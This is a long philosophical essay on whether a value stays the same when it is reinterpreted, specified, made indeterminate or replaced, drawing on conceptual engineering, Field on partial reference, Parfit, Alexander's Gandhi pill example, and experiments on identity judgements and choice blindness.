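In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted Twin Earth to moral words. People on their Moral Twin Earth use "good" to guide their choices and to praise one another, as we do, but their use of the word responds to a different property of actions. If "good" worked like "water", we and they would be talking about different properties and could not disagree. Horgan and Timmons think it obvious that we would disagree about what is really good. If they are right, a moral word's identity depends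 more on what the word does in people's lives than on which property has shaped its use.

Several philosophers have used function to explain how a concept can survive revision. *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering* (Belleri 2021) discusses Sally Haslanger's example of the family, a concept that now includes households people would once have left out. Haslanger argues that the concept has kept its function, which is to help people handle information about how domestic life works: intimacy, raising children, sharing money, and passing on property and traditions. She concludes that a single concept has evolved. Function is also central to Amie Thomasson's account of which revisions preserve a concept.

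A value could survive in the same way. A grandmother who has always cared about family may at first leave out her grandson's husband and later include him. Her concern still leads her to cook large holiday meals and worry about everyone's health. We would naturally say that she still values family and now sees more clearly who belongs to it.

Belleri objects that we can describe a function broadly or narrowly. Before the late twentieth century, people in Western countries organised domestic life around marriage between a man and a woman. One could therefore describe the old concept of family narrowly, as serving to keep track of domestic life within that system, and on that description its function has changed. The way people use the word "family" supports the broad description, while the laws and institutions around it support the narrow one. Some philosophers try to avoid the problem by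 considering only a concept's "central" or "proper" function, but people who argue about the family often disagree about whether marriage is central to it. Describing a function broadly enough would make nearly any reinterpreted value count as the same value, just as redescribing tastes as constant did.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a concept must keep its function to remain the same concept. Kocurek contrasts the view that concepts have their functions essentially with the view that they are like tools. A hammer used as a paperweight is still a hammer. If a value's function is the purpose it originally served, values seem more like tools. A boy's love of his brother's company may once have kept him out of trouble, and he can still have that love as an adult, when it no longer serves that purpose.

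The relevant function is presumably a value's role in guiding choice. Matti Eklund's *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) raises a problem for identifying values by that role. Eklund asks us to imagine a community with a concept that guides action exactly as our concept of what one ought to do does, but that applies to different actions. Its members deliberate with the concept, feel bound by it, and blame people who ignore it. If such a community is possible, two concepts can have the same guiding role and apply to different things. We could not settle which concept to use by asking which we *ought* to use, because the other community would ask the question using its own concept and might get a different answer.

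Eklund considers the reply that a concept's guiding role determines what it applies to, so two concepts with the same role must apply to the same things. This might be true of a concept as general as "ought", but it is not plausible for particular values. Winning cases once filled the lawyer's week, kept her awake at night, and made everything else seem unimportant, and her daughter now does all of that. Even if the two concerns had the same role in her deliberation, they would be different values, because one is about verdicts and the other is about a child.

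In an example from Arbital, a value can be reinterpreted in more than one way while keeping roughly the same function and subject. Some aliens have an inborn sense that what is right is whatever their Hive Queen commands, since she knows everything. Then they begin to doubt that she does. They could go on obeying queens who know a great deal, or they could try to build one who knows as much as possible. A queen's commands would guide them either way, so this similarity doesn't help an alien decide today whether to obey the present queen or work on her successor.

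Belleri looks for unity in what a person is trying to achieve. In her example, a philosopher named Erika asks whether free will is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens. Erika first defines free will as the ability to do otherwise, and later as being the sole source of one's actions. Belleri grants that Erika may have changed the subject, but thinks she is still pursuing the same inquiry because she is still trying to answer her original question. Similarly, a son who spends his life trying to do right by his parents may have a single project throughout, even if his idea of what this involves changes completely. Belleri admits that we must decide case by case whether a question is still the same one, and a critic can raise the same point about the son's project.

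### Making the value more specific

The philosopher Henry Richardson approached a related problem from practical ethics. In "Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems" (1990), he discusses what to do when a general norm, such as a rule or an aim, conflicts with another or does not say what to do in a particular case. He proposes to *specify* the norm, replacing it with a more definite version. To count as a version of the original, the new norm must meet four conditions:

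1. It is the same type of norm, so a requirement remains a requirement and an aim remains an aim.
2. If we read both norms as having no exceptions, any action that carries out the new one also carries out the original.
3. It adds something of substance, such as when, where, how, why, by whom or to whom one should act.
4. What it adds is relevant to the original norm.

For example, a doctor who has always tried to respect her patients' wishes may have to treat a man who refuses food during a fever, but who asked a week earlier for everything possible to be done. She decides to respect the wishes that patients form when they can think clearly. Following this norm is still a way of respecting patients' wishes, and the condition she has added is obviously relevant, whereas a condition such as "only on Tuesdays" would not be.

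Specification deals well with the case of the newspaper editor who came to hide the truth by small steps. Her first change, to publishing the truth about matters that put nobody in danger, meets Richardson's conditions. Her final aim of keeping readers comfortable does not, because hiding the truth is not a way of telling it. A specification of a specification must still fall within the original norm, so no series of specifications could have led her to that aim.

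But a long enough series of specifications can leave very little of the original norm. The editor could decide to publish only truths that her readers already know and enjoy. To judge whether a narrowing is justified, Richardson asks whether the more specific norm fits well with the person's other norms and makes the whole set more acceptable to her on reflection. So his four conditions identify the possible versions of a norm, and the person has to choose among them by what she endorses.

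The villagers would find two versions, "have warm evenings by lighting fires" and "have warm evenings by serving chillies", and both say how to carry out the old aim. It is uncertain whether they meet the second condition, because that depends on whether an evening with only a fire, or only chillies, is a warm evening in the old sense. Someone has to translate the old norm into the new terms before using Richardson's test.

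Many reinterpretations also widen a value. The grandmother who includes her grandson's husband now does things for family that her old norm, as she understood it, did not cover. Her case was the best one for sameness of function, but it fails as a specification. Much moral progress fails in the same way, because people extend to strangers a concern they once had only for their neighbours. Richardson was explaining how to apply a norm in new circumstances, and he would have no reason to treat every widening as a break. Meeting his conditions is good evidence that a value has survived, but a person who fails to meet them may still have kept her value.

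### When no fact decides

There may sometimes be no fact about whether a reinterpreted value is the old one. Hartry Field's *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) discusses a case of this kind in physics. Newton and his followers spoke of an object's mass, but relativity has two quantities they might have meant: *proper mass*, which is the same however fast the object moves, and *relativistic mass*, which increases with speed. An object with a proper mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms at 60% of the speed of light. At the speed of an airliner, the two differ by less than one part in a trillion, so the Newtonians had no reason to distinguish them.

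The Newtonians believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass, and that an object's mass does not depend on how fast it is moving relative to the observer, which is true only of proper mass. Field saw nothing that would make one of these quantities, rather than the other, the real referent of "mass". As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, the word in Newtonian use partially referred to both.

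The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had drawn the more radical conclusion that the new physics replaced one subject with another. In passages that Norton quotes, Kuhn says that Newtonian and Einsteinian concepts of the same name have different physical referents, since Newtonian mass is conserved while Einsteinian mass can turn into energy. Field's account lets much of what the Newtonians said remain true, because it counts a sentence about mass as true if it is true of both quantities, false if it is false of both, and otherwise neither.

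We can treat the villagers' value in the same way. Before the discovery, it was partially directed at fires and partially at chillies. They preferred an evening with both to an evening with neither, but there is no fact about whether they preferred an evening with only a fire to one with only chillies. So neither the fire map nor the chilli map preserves what they valued better than the other does. But if they now took up ice baths and called that their old love of warmth, they would be wrong however we interpreted them.

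Stephen Stich's work on belief suggests that the indeterminacy may go deeper. *Eliminativists* in the philosophy of mind argue that beliefs are the posits of an everyday theory of the mind, that this theory is radically false, and that beliefs therefore do not exist (Stich and Ravenscroft 1994, *What is folk psychology?*). The last step needs an assumption about reference. If "belief" can refer only to something that fits most of the everyday theory, then there are no beliefs, because nothing fits. If it refers to whatever brain states have prompted our talk of beliefs, then beliefs exist and we were mistaken about what they are like.

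Stich once argued for eliminating beliefs. He later thought that our intuitions about reference are too idiosyncratic to support that conclusion, and that the eliminativist's claim might be neither true nor false. *Eliminativism and the Theory of Reference* (Jackson 2009) discusses his solution, which is to reject the step that made the debate depend on a theory of reference. The difficulty was not new. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, Richard Rorty had seemed to say both that sensations do not exist and that they are nothing but brain processes. One commentator compared this to saying that talk of Zeus's thunderbolts is really about electrical discharges, which made it hard to see how eliminating something differs from explaining what it consists of.

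Suppose a woman values honesty, which she takes to mean never asserting what she does not believe. Neuroscientists then convince her that nothing in the brain closely resembles a belief. She could say that honesty turns out to concern certain complicated brain states, or that honesty was an illusion and she now cares about something else involving those states. She might act the same way in either case. If Stich is right about belief, there may be no fact about which description is correct, and reinterpreting her value would differ from replacing it only in how she described the change. This is more plausible in her case than in the lawyer's, because the lawyer's old and new values still lead to different choices about where to spend a Tuesday evening.

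Indeterminacy is most awkward for people who think the original value must persist. They need a test with a definite answer, and sameness of referent is the only one here with the logical form of identity. Natural latents could support this test by showing that a later agent can still find what the earlier agent cared about. But if the old value partially referred to two things, the question of whether that very value has been kept has no definite answer. They could instead forbid only changes that would lose the value on every reasonable interpretation, which would rule out the ice baths and permit both maps.

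People who care more about continuity can easily accept partial reference, since they never expected a yes-or-no answer. They need the tests of function and specification to help identify which parts of a value have survived. But they also have to say how broadly they are describing the function, because how much continuity they find depends on it.

People who think endorsement is enough can accept a change without testing whether the value is still the same, but they do need something like de Blanc's formula. A villager cannot sensibly approve of the fire map unless she knows it would have her buy wood and go without chillies. If she says she will accept the map only because it preserves what she always valued, she has set a condition that, on Field's account, the map neither meets nor fails to meet. She then has to decide whether she would still choose the fire without that condition.

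## Whether endorsement is evidence of sameness

Suppose the villager drops her condition and approves of the fire map. Her approval doesn't prove that the map has kept her old value, though her neighbours might take it as a sign of this because they think she should know better than anyone. Approval can't prove sameness because the two follow different logical rules.

People can keep a desire without approving of it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug today just as he did yesterday, but he would be glad to lose the desire.

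Sameness also holds in both directions, whereas a person may approve of a change but not of its reversal. Callard's student finds symphonies dull and approves of coming to love them, but once she loves them, she would hate to find them dull again. If her approval meant that she kept her value and her disapproval meant that she lost it, then whether the same two states of mind shared a value would depend on which one she started from.

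A defender could keep only half of this test, saying that approval shows sameness but disapproval shows nothing. This removes the contradiction, but a longer series of changes poses a problem for it.

### Ten approved steps

An agent might give honesty a weight of 1 in its decisions, where 0 means not caring about honesty at all. It approves of any change that lowers the current weight by up to 0.1 and rejects any larger drop. If someone offers it a series of 0.1 reductions, it approves of going from 1 to 0.9, then from 0.9 to 0.8, and after ten such steps the weight is 0.

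| Weight now | Lowest weight the agent approves | Its verdict on a weight of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Rejects |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | Rejects |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | Rejects |
| 0.1 | 0 | Approves |

Sameness is transitive, so if each approval showed that the value was still the same, caring fully about honesty and not caring about it at all would be the same value. The agent makes ten decisions in this series, and at nine of them it would have rejected the final result.

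Requiring the agent to approve each change afterward as well as beforehand doesn't help. Suppose it judges past changes with the same tolerance, so that at 0.9 it approves of having moved down from 1. It then approves every step both before and after, and the series still ends at 0.

One might object that honesty with a weight of 0.9 is the same value with a lower priority, as hospitality was for the villagers who began to put privacy first. The agent would then keep its value for nine steps and lose it at the tenth. But it approves of all ten steps by the same rule, so we can't use its approval to tell a change that keeps the value from one that loses it.

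The example adapts a story from Scott Alexander's (2012) *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Gandhi refuses a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer, even for $1 million. Then someone offers him $1 million to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to murder. He would still be a committed pacifist, and he could give the money to charity, so he accepts. After reflection, he might decide to take five of these pills and stop at 95% of his original reluctance. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is already at 95%, so he cares a little less about pacifism than the original Gandhi did. If each successive Gandhi is comfortable becoming 5% more murderous than he already is, the last one ends up killing people in the streets of Delhi.

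A person can approve of a change without having any opinion about sameness, as the money in the story shows. Gandhi takes the first pill because he thinks the good that a million dollars can do is worth losing a little of his pacifism. He could think this while being certain that the pill will change what he values.

Someone who believes in idealised endorsement will reply that Gandhi was badly informed, but better information wouldn't make his verdicts a better guide to sameness. If he had foreseen the whole series, he might have refused the first pill, which would have protected his pacifism. But as Alexander points out, a Gandhi at 99% might act almost exactly like the original. The far-sighted Gandhi would be rejecting a change that leaves his value nearly as it was because he fears the changes that would follow.

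Alexander's remedy is a "Schelling fence", a boundary that a person commits in advance to defend. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or he could give the things he treasures most to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth. With this fence, the original Gandhi approves of the fifth pill and rejects the sixth, although they have about the same effect on him, because his approval depends on where he can trust himself to stop.

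Approval might still be evidence of sameness without being proof, but the evidence gets weaker as changes accumulate. If each approved change has a 95% chance of keeping the value, independently of the others, the chance that ten changes all keep it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

### Approval that would follow any outcome

A person's approval of a change is stronger evidence that her value survived if she would have been unlikely to approve of a replacement. Suppose survival and replacement seem equally likely at first. A strict person would approve 90% of the time if her value had survived and 10% of the time if it had been replaced, so her approval raises the probability of survival from 50% to 90%. An easygoing person would approve 95% of the time if his value had survived and 90% of the time if it had been replaced, so his approval raises the probability only to about 51%, even if he is sincere.

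Many agents will be like the easygoing person once a change is complete. Yudkowsky describes two consistent agents, one that has erased its feelings about warmth and one that cares about the motion of particles. The first has plainly not kept its value, but it will go on approving of its state as steadily as the second.

Arbital describes a case with three stable outcomes. A man has always believed that goodness is whatever God wants, and he stops believing in God. He might spend his life lamenting God's absence. He might look for the nearest thing to God and base his morality on that. Or he might give up the theory and return to the moral feelings he had before he adopted it. A simple agent that had fully settled into any of these states would not want to move to another, so we can't tell from its being settled which outcome is most faithful to the value it began with.

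It would be better to ask the man before he settles, while he is still confused and does not yet have the values that one of the outcomes would give him. But his answer may still favour one outcome for reasons that have little to do with faithfulness. In another example from Arbital, Alice believes that property can change hands only by consent. She then begins to worry that property is made of atoms and that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. She could give up on ownership, restate her theory in terms of atoms, or start again from her basic feelings about owning things and deserving rewards. Arbital notes that her current theory influences her intuitions. If she prefers to keep it, that may be only because she is used to it, so her preference does not show that she valued the theory rather than the feelings beneath it.

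Humans are also less consistent than these imaginary agents. We can't rewrite our own minds, so if a philosopher persuades someone that warmth is worthless, she still has her old feelings about it. Arbital suggests that she could "just snap out of it". Until she does, she still cares about something she no longer endorses. Her pleasure on the first warm day of spring is better evidence of whether she still values warmth than anything she says in favour of giving it up.

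### A kinder man and a crueller one

Psychological experiments suggest that people's opinions about sameness depend partly on what they approve of. Approval would be more useful as evidence if people formed those opinions separately, because a woman could then compare her approval of a change with her opinion about whether her value is still the same.

Some of this evidence comes from research on the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker who survived an 1848 accident that drove an iron rod through his brain. He became much crueller, and some of his friends and family said he was "no longer Gage". Philosophers have often taken the case to suggest that a person who changes enough ceases to exist. Tobia suspected that the direction of the change mattered as well as its size.

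He recruited 140 people online and gave each of them one of two stories. In one, a kind man called Phineas becomes cruel after such an accident. In the other, a cruel man becomes kind. Participants then read about a disagreement between Art, who thinks that the man after the accident is still Phineas, and Bart, who thinks that Phineas no longer exists. They answered on a scale from 1 (strong agreement with Art) to 7 (strong agreement with Bart). The average was 2.61 when Phineas became kinder and 3.26 when he became crueller.

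Both averages are below the midpoint of 4, so people in both groups tended to think the man was still Phineas. The two groups differ by about 0.36 standard deviations, which is fairly small. Approval seems to have influenced people's answers without determining them.

Tobia's second study, also with 140 people, compared Parfit's story of the young Russian with a reversed version. In the reversed version, the young man has anti-socialist ideals and makes his wife promise to help keep the land from the peasants, but years later he wants to give it to them. People agreed more strongly that he was still the same man when he had become generous, with an average of 2.85 against 3.63 for the original story (lower numbers mean stronger agreement). Tobia reports a difference of 0.40 standard deviations, but the standard deviations he prints imply about 0.33.

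This result is harder to interpret than the one about Phineas, because the question combined two issues, whether the husband is the same man and whether he can release his wife from her promise. Art says that he can release her, and Bart says that he can't. The peasants get the land if Bart is right in Parfit's story, and if Art is right in the reversed one. Someone who merely wanted the peasants to have the land would therefore give the answers that Tobia found, even if she had no opinion about whether the husband was the same man.

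Tobia also discusses *Flowers for Algernon*, a novel in which an operation makes Charlie, a man with a mental disability, highly intelligent, until the effect wears off. One commentator describes the intelligent Charlie as the real Charlie, previously hidden, while another describes his decline as a moment of death. Yet Charlie ends up much as he began. If the improvement did not make him someone else, it is hard to see why undoing it should. These commentators seem to treat sameness like approval, which can apply to a change but not to its reversal.

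Tobia leaves open what his results show. If the direction of a change is irrelevant to personal identity, they are a reason to distrust intuitions about cases like Gage's. People who say that a man is "no longer Gage" may just be exaggerating, as when someone says "I'm not myself today". But if improvement does help to make someone the same person, approval would be relevant evidence. Tobia mentions one difficulty for this view: the crueller Gage still seems to be his mother's son and to owe the same taxes. The view would be even harder to accept for values. The young Russian's wife might think that his ideals had matured while the peasants thought that he had betrayed them, and whether he still had his old value would depend on which of them was right about property.

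### Nations, bands and scientific papers

People might judge other people generously because they have to live and work with them. *Normative judgments and individual essence* (De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the effect extends beyond people, using stories about a nation, a university, a conference, a rock band and a scientific paper. In one story, most regions of a country go from teaching people to speak freely to teaching them to discriminate against one another. Another version reverses the change.

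The analysis included 234 people, who answered on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers meant that the original thing no longer existed. The average was 5.67 when the thing got worse and 4.99 when it improved. Unlike in Tobia's studies, people tended to say in both cases that the thing was no longer the same, but they were again more inclined to say so when they disliked the result.

What counts as an improvement depends on who is judging. In a second study, De Freitas and colleagues described a conference and a scout club that became more liberal or more conservative. People who read the same description disagreed about whether the organisation had kept its identity. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to say that it had lost its identity by becoming liberal, and liberals were more likely to say so when it became conservative. The correlations with political views were about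 0.25, so those views accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the answers.

The simplest explanation would be that people call something "not the same" to complain about it. De Freitas and colleagues tested this with 640 people and a story about the Iserlohn Institute, an imaginary school in Nazi Germany that taught both ordinary academic subjects and Nazi ideology. Some participants read that the school's real essence was its academic teaching, and others read that it was the ideology. In the story, a new rector then abolished one kind of course. In the averages below, higher numbers again mean that the old institute no longer existed.

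| What the school was at heart | After it kept only academic subjects | After it kept only Nazi ideology |
|---|---|---|
| Academic teaching | 4.45 | 6.00 |
| Nazi ideology | 5.46 | 4.04 |

When people believed the school had been Nazi at heart, they were more likely to say it had ceased to exist if it improved. They were presumably not expressing approval of Nazi teaching. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people judge sameness by what they take a thing's essence to be, and assume that essence is good unless told otherwise. An earlier pilot study produced the same reversal, but too weakly to be statistically significant.

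If people think about values in this way, a woman who believes that her love for her brother was basically good will tend to see it as the same love after it becomes gentler and wiser. A man who has decided that his ambition was always vanity may think he has lost it when it turns into a wish to do good work. Whether they think a value has stayed the same would depend on how they feel about the old value as well as the new one. But the Iserlohn study also gives some reason for optimism, because people's answers changed when they learned more about what the school had been like.

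Rose, Schaffer and Tobia, in *Folk Teleology Drives Persistence Judgments*, offer a rival explanation, which is that people judge whether something still exists by whether it still serves its purpose. They describe an earlier experiment about a rock whose function was to provide minerals for micro-organisms. People's answers depended on whether the rock still did this, and it made no detectable difference whether the rock had a small dent or was now powder.

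To compare purpose with improvement, Rose and colleagues adapted De Freitas and colleagues' stories about the university, the band and the scientific paper, and added one about a gardening tool. Each thing either kept or lost its purpose, and either got better or worse. In one version, the Iserlohn Institute got better but lost its purpose as a school when it stopped teaching and became an organisation that helped Jews. In the averages below, higher numbers mean that people thought the original thing still existed.

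| Thing | Purpose kept | Purpose lost | Change for the better | Change for the worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 4.24 | 2.75 | 3.83 | 3.15 |
| Band | 4.00 | 2.29 | 3.43 | 2.87 |
| Scientific paper | 3.94 | 2.35 | 3.29 | 3.01 |
| Gardening tool | 4.35 | 3.47 | 4.02 | 3.81 |

Purpose mattered more than improvement in all four cases. People were more likely to say that the university and the band had survived if they had improved, which partly replicates the results of De Freitas and colleagues. For the paper and the tool, the difference between improvement and decline was small enough to be due to chance. Rose and colleagues excluded between 27% and 41% of participants in each study for failing comprehension questions.

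In four further studies, Rose and colleagues asked people how well the changed thing fitted its purpose, how morally good it was, and whether it was still the same thing. They then used a computer program to search for the pattern of causes that best fitted the answers. In every case, only the judgement about purpose came out as a direct cause of the judgement about sameness. For the university and the paper, moral judgements influenced judgements about sameness only through judgements about purpose. For the band, the judgement about sameness influenced the moral judgement instead.

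A program of this kind infers causes from correlations among answers people give in one sitting, so its results are less reliable than those of an experiment that changes one thing at a time. Even if purpose explains people's judgements, approval may still influence them. Rose and colleagues suggest that people tend to attribute good purposes to things and therefore see an improvement as consistent with a thing's purpose. Someone who asks herself what her loyalty to her family is for, for example, will probably name a purpose she approves of.

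None of Rose and colleagues' four cases was about a person. *Reply to decision letter reviews* discusses further evidence about persons, from a replication of a 2014 study by George Newman and colleagues. In one part of the replication, 803 Americans rated how far various changes revealed someone's true self. Morally good changes received an average of 68.4, morally bad ones 54.9, and neutral ones 45.7. This effect is related to Tobia's but distinct from it, because a person could act against his true self and still be the same person.

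### Answers that people took for their own

Whether people believe a view is their own can also affect whether they approve of it. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked people walking through a park to fill in a short survey about morality. The 160 volunteers rated 12 statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). About half rated general principles, such as whether a society should put the welfare of its citizens above their personal integrity. The rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the state should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

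The researchers had stuck a slip of paper over some of the statements on the first page. When a participant turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of glue there and came off, revealing statements with the opposite meaning. The participant's ratings were still in place, so someone who had strongly agreed that the state should not monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

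Participants corrected just under half of the reversed answers, usually saying that they must have misread the question. But 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and many defended the reversed answer. Three people who did not know the original answers read transcripts of the participants' explanations. For 53% of participants, all three agreed that at least one explanation clearly supported the opposite of the original view.

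Indifference doesn't seem to explain this. The answers participants failed to correct had moved an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People with more extreme answers were more likely to notice, but participants still failed to correct nearly a third of the reversals at the ends of the scale. Participants who said they had strong moral opinions noticed no more often than the others. Whether the statement was a general principle or a current issue made no clear difference overall.

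A few minutes earlier, the same people had read the statement and chosen the opposite answer. The difference was that the page now showed an answer they took to be their own. Their arguments for it were not evidence that they had held the view all along, although they probably believed they had.

Hall and colleagues consider whether the participants had any real attitude to begin with. They are reluctant to conclude that half the Swedish population has no opinions about the most prominent moral issues of the day. Still, agreeing with a sentence about welfare and integrity is much less than having a value that guides one's choices. A doctor who has spent twenty years protecting her patients' privacy might notice much sooner that someone had reversed her answer. The results offer slight support for this, since politically active people were better at spotting reversals on current issues than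 on general principles.

If the effects vanish within minutes, they are weak evidence about values, which people may hold for decades. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) examines how long such effects last. The researchers showed 32 people in Singapore pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials they then presented the rejected face as the chosen one and asked for an explanation. Participants pointed out the switch at the time on only 17% of these trials. Afterwards they rated every face separately, and 25 rated the faces again about 16 days later.

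Taya and colleagues measured how much more attractive people found the face they had really chosen than the one they had rejected. The averages below are in standard deviations of each person's ratings.

| What happened after the choice | Same day | About 16 days later |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained the real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained the false choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

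On the same day, explaining a choice strengthened people's preference for whichever face they thought they had picked. Two weeks later there was no detectable difference, though 25 people are too few to rule out a small one.

Changes in political attitudes may last longer. Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020) report in *Depolarizing American voters* that an earlier study by Strandberg found such changes a week after people accepted false answers. They also describe two studies during elections, in which false answers shifted people's voting intentions in Sweden but not in Argentina.

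Their own experiment took place in New York before the 2016 presidential election. Participants compared Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as courage and experience. For 69 of the participants, the researchers secretly moved many of the answers towards the middle of the scale and then told nearly all of them that most of their answers were "open-minded". When the researchers asked why, 94% gave a justification, compared with 90% of a control group that saw its real scores.

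Yet the false scores had no measurable effect on how participants next rated each candidate's competence as a leader. The gap between their ratings of Clinton and Trump was about as large as in the control group. So people can explain at some length why they are moderate while their other judgements remain as partisan as before. The candidate ratings would be a better guide to what these voters cared about than their approval of their own open-mindedness.

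### Two judgements that are not independent

Approval makes people somewhat more likely to say that a changed thing is still the same, and believing that a view is their own can lead people to endorse it. Neither judgement is therefore an independent check on the other. Suppose a woman who loved warmth now cares about the motion of particles. She likes what she has become, and partly for that reason she feels that she has been true to her old love. That feeling makes her approve of the change even more. She may count her approval and her feeling of having stayed true as two separate reasons for confidence, although each has influenced the other.

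None of these experiments asked people whether a value was still the same. Tobia asked about persons, De Freitas and Rose asked about institutions and objects, and Hall and Strandberg asked participants to explain survey answers. Most participants were also judging an invented stranger or school, whereas someone whose own values have changed can remember holding the old ones. This might make her more accurate, or give her a stronger motive to believe she has been consistent. It is reasonable to expect that approval and judgements of sameness affect each other for values too, but the experiments did not measure how strongly.

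A person's approval can still give others evidence that she has kept the same value if she checked this before approving. Suppose the villager reads the diary she kept before the discovery and finds that she wrote about the fire on every page and hardly mentioned the chillies. She says she would have refused the fire map if she had found the opposite. Her approval then gives her neighbours good evidence about her old value, because she would probably not have approved if the map had failed to preserve it. It gives the villager herself no evidence beyond what she read in the diary.

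The record has to date from before the change, and her present feelings must not be able to alter it. Hall and colleagues had such a record of what their participants had really said, because the slip with the original statements was still stuck to the back of the clipboard.

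## Endorsing the outright replacement of a value

The villager read her diary to find out whether her old value had survived. Others, like the lawyer who came to live for her daughter, know that their old value is gone and approve of the new one. The lawyer's approval must therefore rest on something other than the belief that she has kept her old value.

### When the old value gives a reason to drop it

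The old value itself may give a person grounds to endorse replacing it. Parfit describes a case that he names after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a house and hears the owner calling the police, who are at least 15 minutes away. The robber threatens to shoot the owner's children one by one unless he gets the gold from the safe within five minutes. If the owner opens the safe, the robber may well kill the whole family, because they could describe his car. If the owner refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he means it. But the owner has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He drinks it, reels about the room, and says that he loves his children, so he asks the robber to kill them. Threats and torture no longer work on the owner, and the robber can only flee.

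Parfit concludes that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. The drug in his example disrupts the father's reasoning and need not change what he values. But a drug that made the father stop caring about his children for an hour might defeat the threat just as well, and he would take it because he loves them.

The father should not infer that indifference is a good attitude to have towards his children. Parfit rejects a principle that would allow this inference, namely that if it is rational to give yourself a motive and irrational to get rid of it, then acting on it cannot be irrational. It would be irrational for the father to sober up while the robber is in the house, but what he does while drugged is still irrational. Parfit (2001) also points out that different dispositions can be in our interests at different times. Once the robber has gone, the father no longer needs to be indifferent.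 If the drug were permanent, however, he would no longer want the antidote, since agents normally try to keep their goals. He therefore has to arrange to be changed back before he takes the drug.

Parfit's Kate has a longer-lasting motive of this kind. She thinks that the best life for her is the happiest one, and that it is irrational to act against her own interests. But her strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible, so she often works until she is exhausted and depressed. She considers this overwork irrational, but she also knows that if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her and she would be less happy overall. Someone who cared only about happiness could therefore have a reason to start caring more about something else, such as writing good books, without claiming that this is what she had meant by happiness.

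### Two agents with one new goal

Agents might also replace their goals as part of a bargain. Suppose one agent cares only about warmth and another only about light. They fight over the same fuel, which leaves each with 40 units of what it wants. If both adopted the goal of maximizing the total of warmth and light, they could stop fighting and produce 70 units of each. Each agent approves of the merger by its old goal, because it would get 70 units of what it wants instead of 40. Afterwards, each also cares about something it did not care about before.

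A badly chosen joint goal could defeat the purpose of the bargain. Suppose the agents agree to maximise the sum of warmth and light, and later find a way to turn all their fuel into 200 units of light and no warmth. They would do it, because they now produce only 140 units in total, and the agent that merged for the sake of warmth would have helped to eliminate it. If they had agreed to maximise warmth multiplied by light, they would refuse, since 70 × 70 is 4,900 and 0 × 200 is 0. Before it merges, the agent that loves warmth has to consider every situation in which the new goal might guide it, because it will not defend the old goal afterwards.

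They could instead keep their goals and promise to share the fuel. According to Darwall's *Rational Agent, Rational Act* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argues that people should accept a theory he calls constrained maximisation. Under this theory, they should keep mutually beneficial agreements even when they would gain by breaking them, and otherwise do whatever is best for themselves. People who are known to reason this way can make agreements that others cannot.

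Parfit replies that someone might do better still by seeming trustworthy and breaking promises in secret. He therefore considers people who cannot lie convincingly and who would benefit from becoming trustworthy. If this required them to believe that it is rational to keep promises even at a loss to themselves, they might have to hire hypnotists, who would also have to make them forget the hypnosis. A man with a fatal illness could not go on believing that he was healthy if he remembered paying a hypnotist to make him believe it. Values seem to differ from beliefs in this respect, since a woman can remember that she took up gardening only to please her husband and still love it.

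Parfit also denies that the benefits of believing something are evidence that it is true. Likewise, the agent has a reason to merge because the merger is good for warmth, but that reason does not show that light is worth caring about.

### Wanting to be rid of a desire

Sometimes the old value gives no reason for the change. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) describes Giang, who values seriousness in books, films, work and conversation, and thinks that joking with his friends would waste time. But he would like to value seriousness slightly less and frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does, and he expects that spending time with her would have this effect. He has nothing to gain by the standard of seriousness, and approves of the change because he has a desire about his own desires.

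Giang wants only an adjustment, but an actor who has lived for applause might want a complete replacement. He is sick of wanting applause and wishes he cared about the plays instead. If he wishes this because he hopes to sleep better, he is giving up one value for the sake of another, his peace of mind. But he may simply think applause is not worth caring about.

Lewis holds that to value something is to desire to desire it. On this account, the actor has valued the plays all along and merely desired applause, so changing his desires would make them match a value he already had. This seems too generous if he has spent 20 years choosing parts by the size of the audience. If a value has to guide a person's choices, he valued applause rather than the plays.

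Wanting to replace a value doesn't guarantee that the change is an improvement. A soldier may be ashamed of pitying his prisoners and want to feel nothing for them. He may approve of the change before and after, even though his pity was better than his wish to lose it.

### Losing God

A person may also approve of replacing a value because it rested on a false belief. The man in Arbital's example who stopped believing in God could despair, look for a substitute, or return to the feelings he had before he adopted the theory that goodness is whatever God wants.

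The man who despairs may be the one who has kept his value most strictly, even though despair looks like losing it. He still cares about doing the will of a God who exists, and he suffers because he believes he cannot.

The man who looks for a substitute might settle on doing what a perfectly wise and kind person would want. If he says this is what he had always meant by God, he is probably wrong, since he used to pray to someone he thought could hear him. If he instead says he has found something else to live by, he is openly replacing his value.

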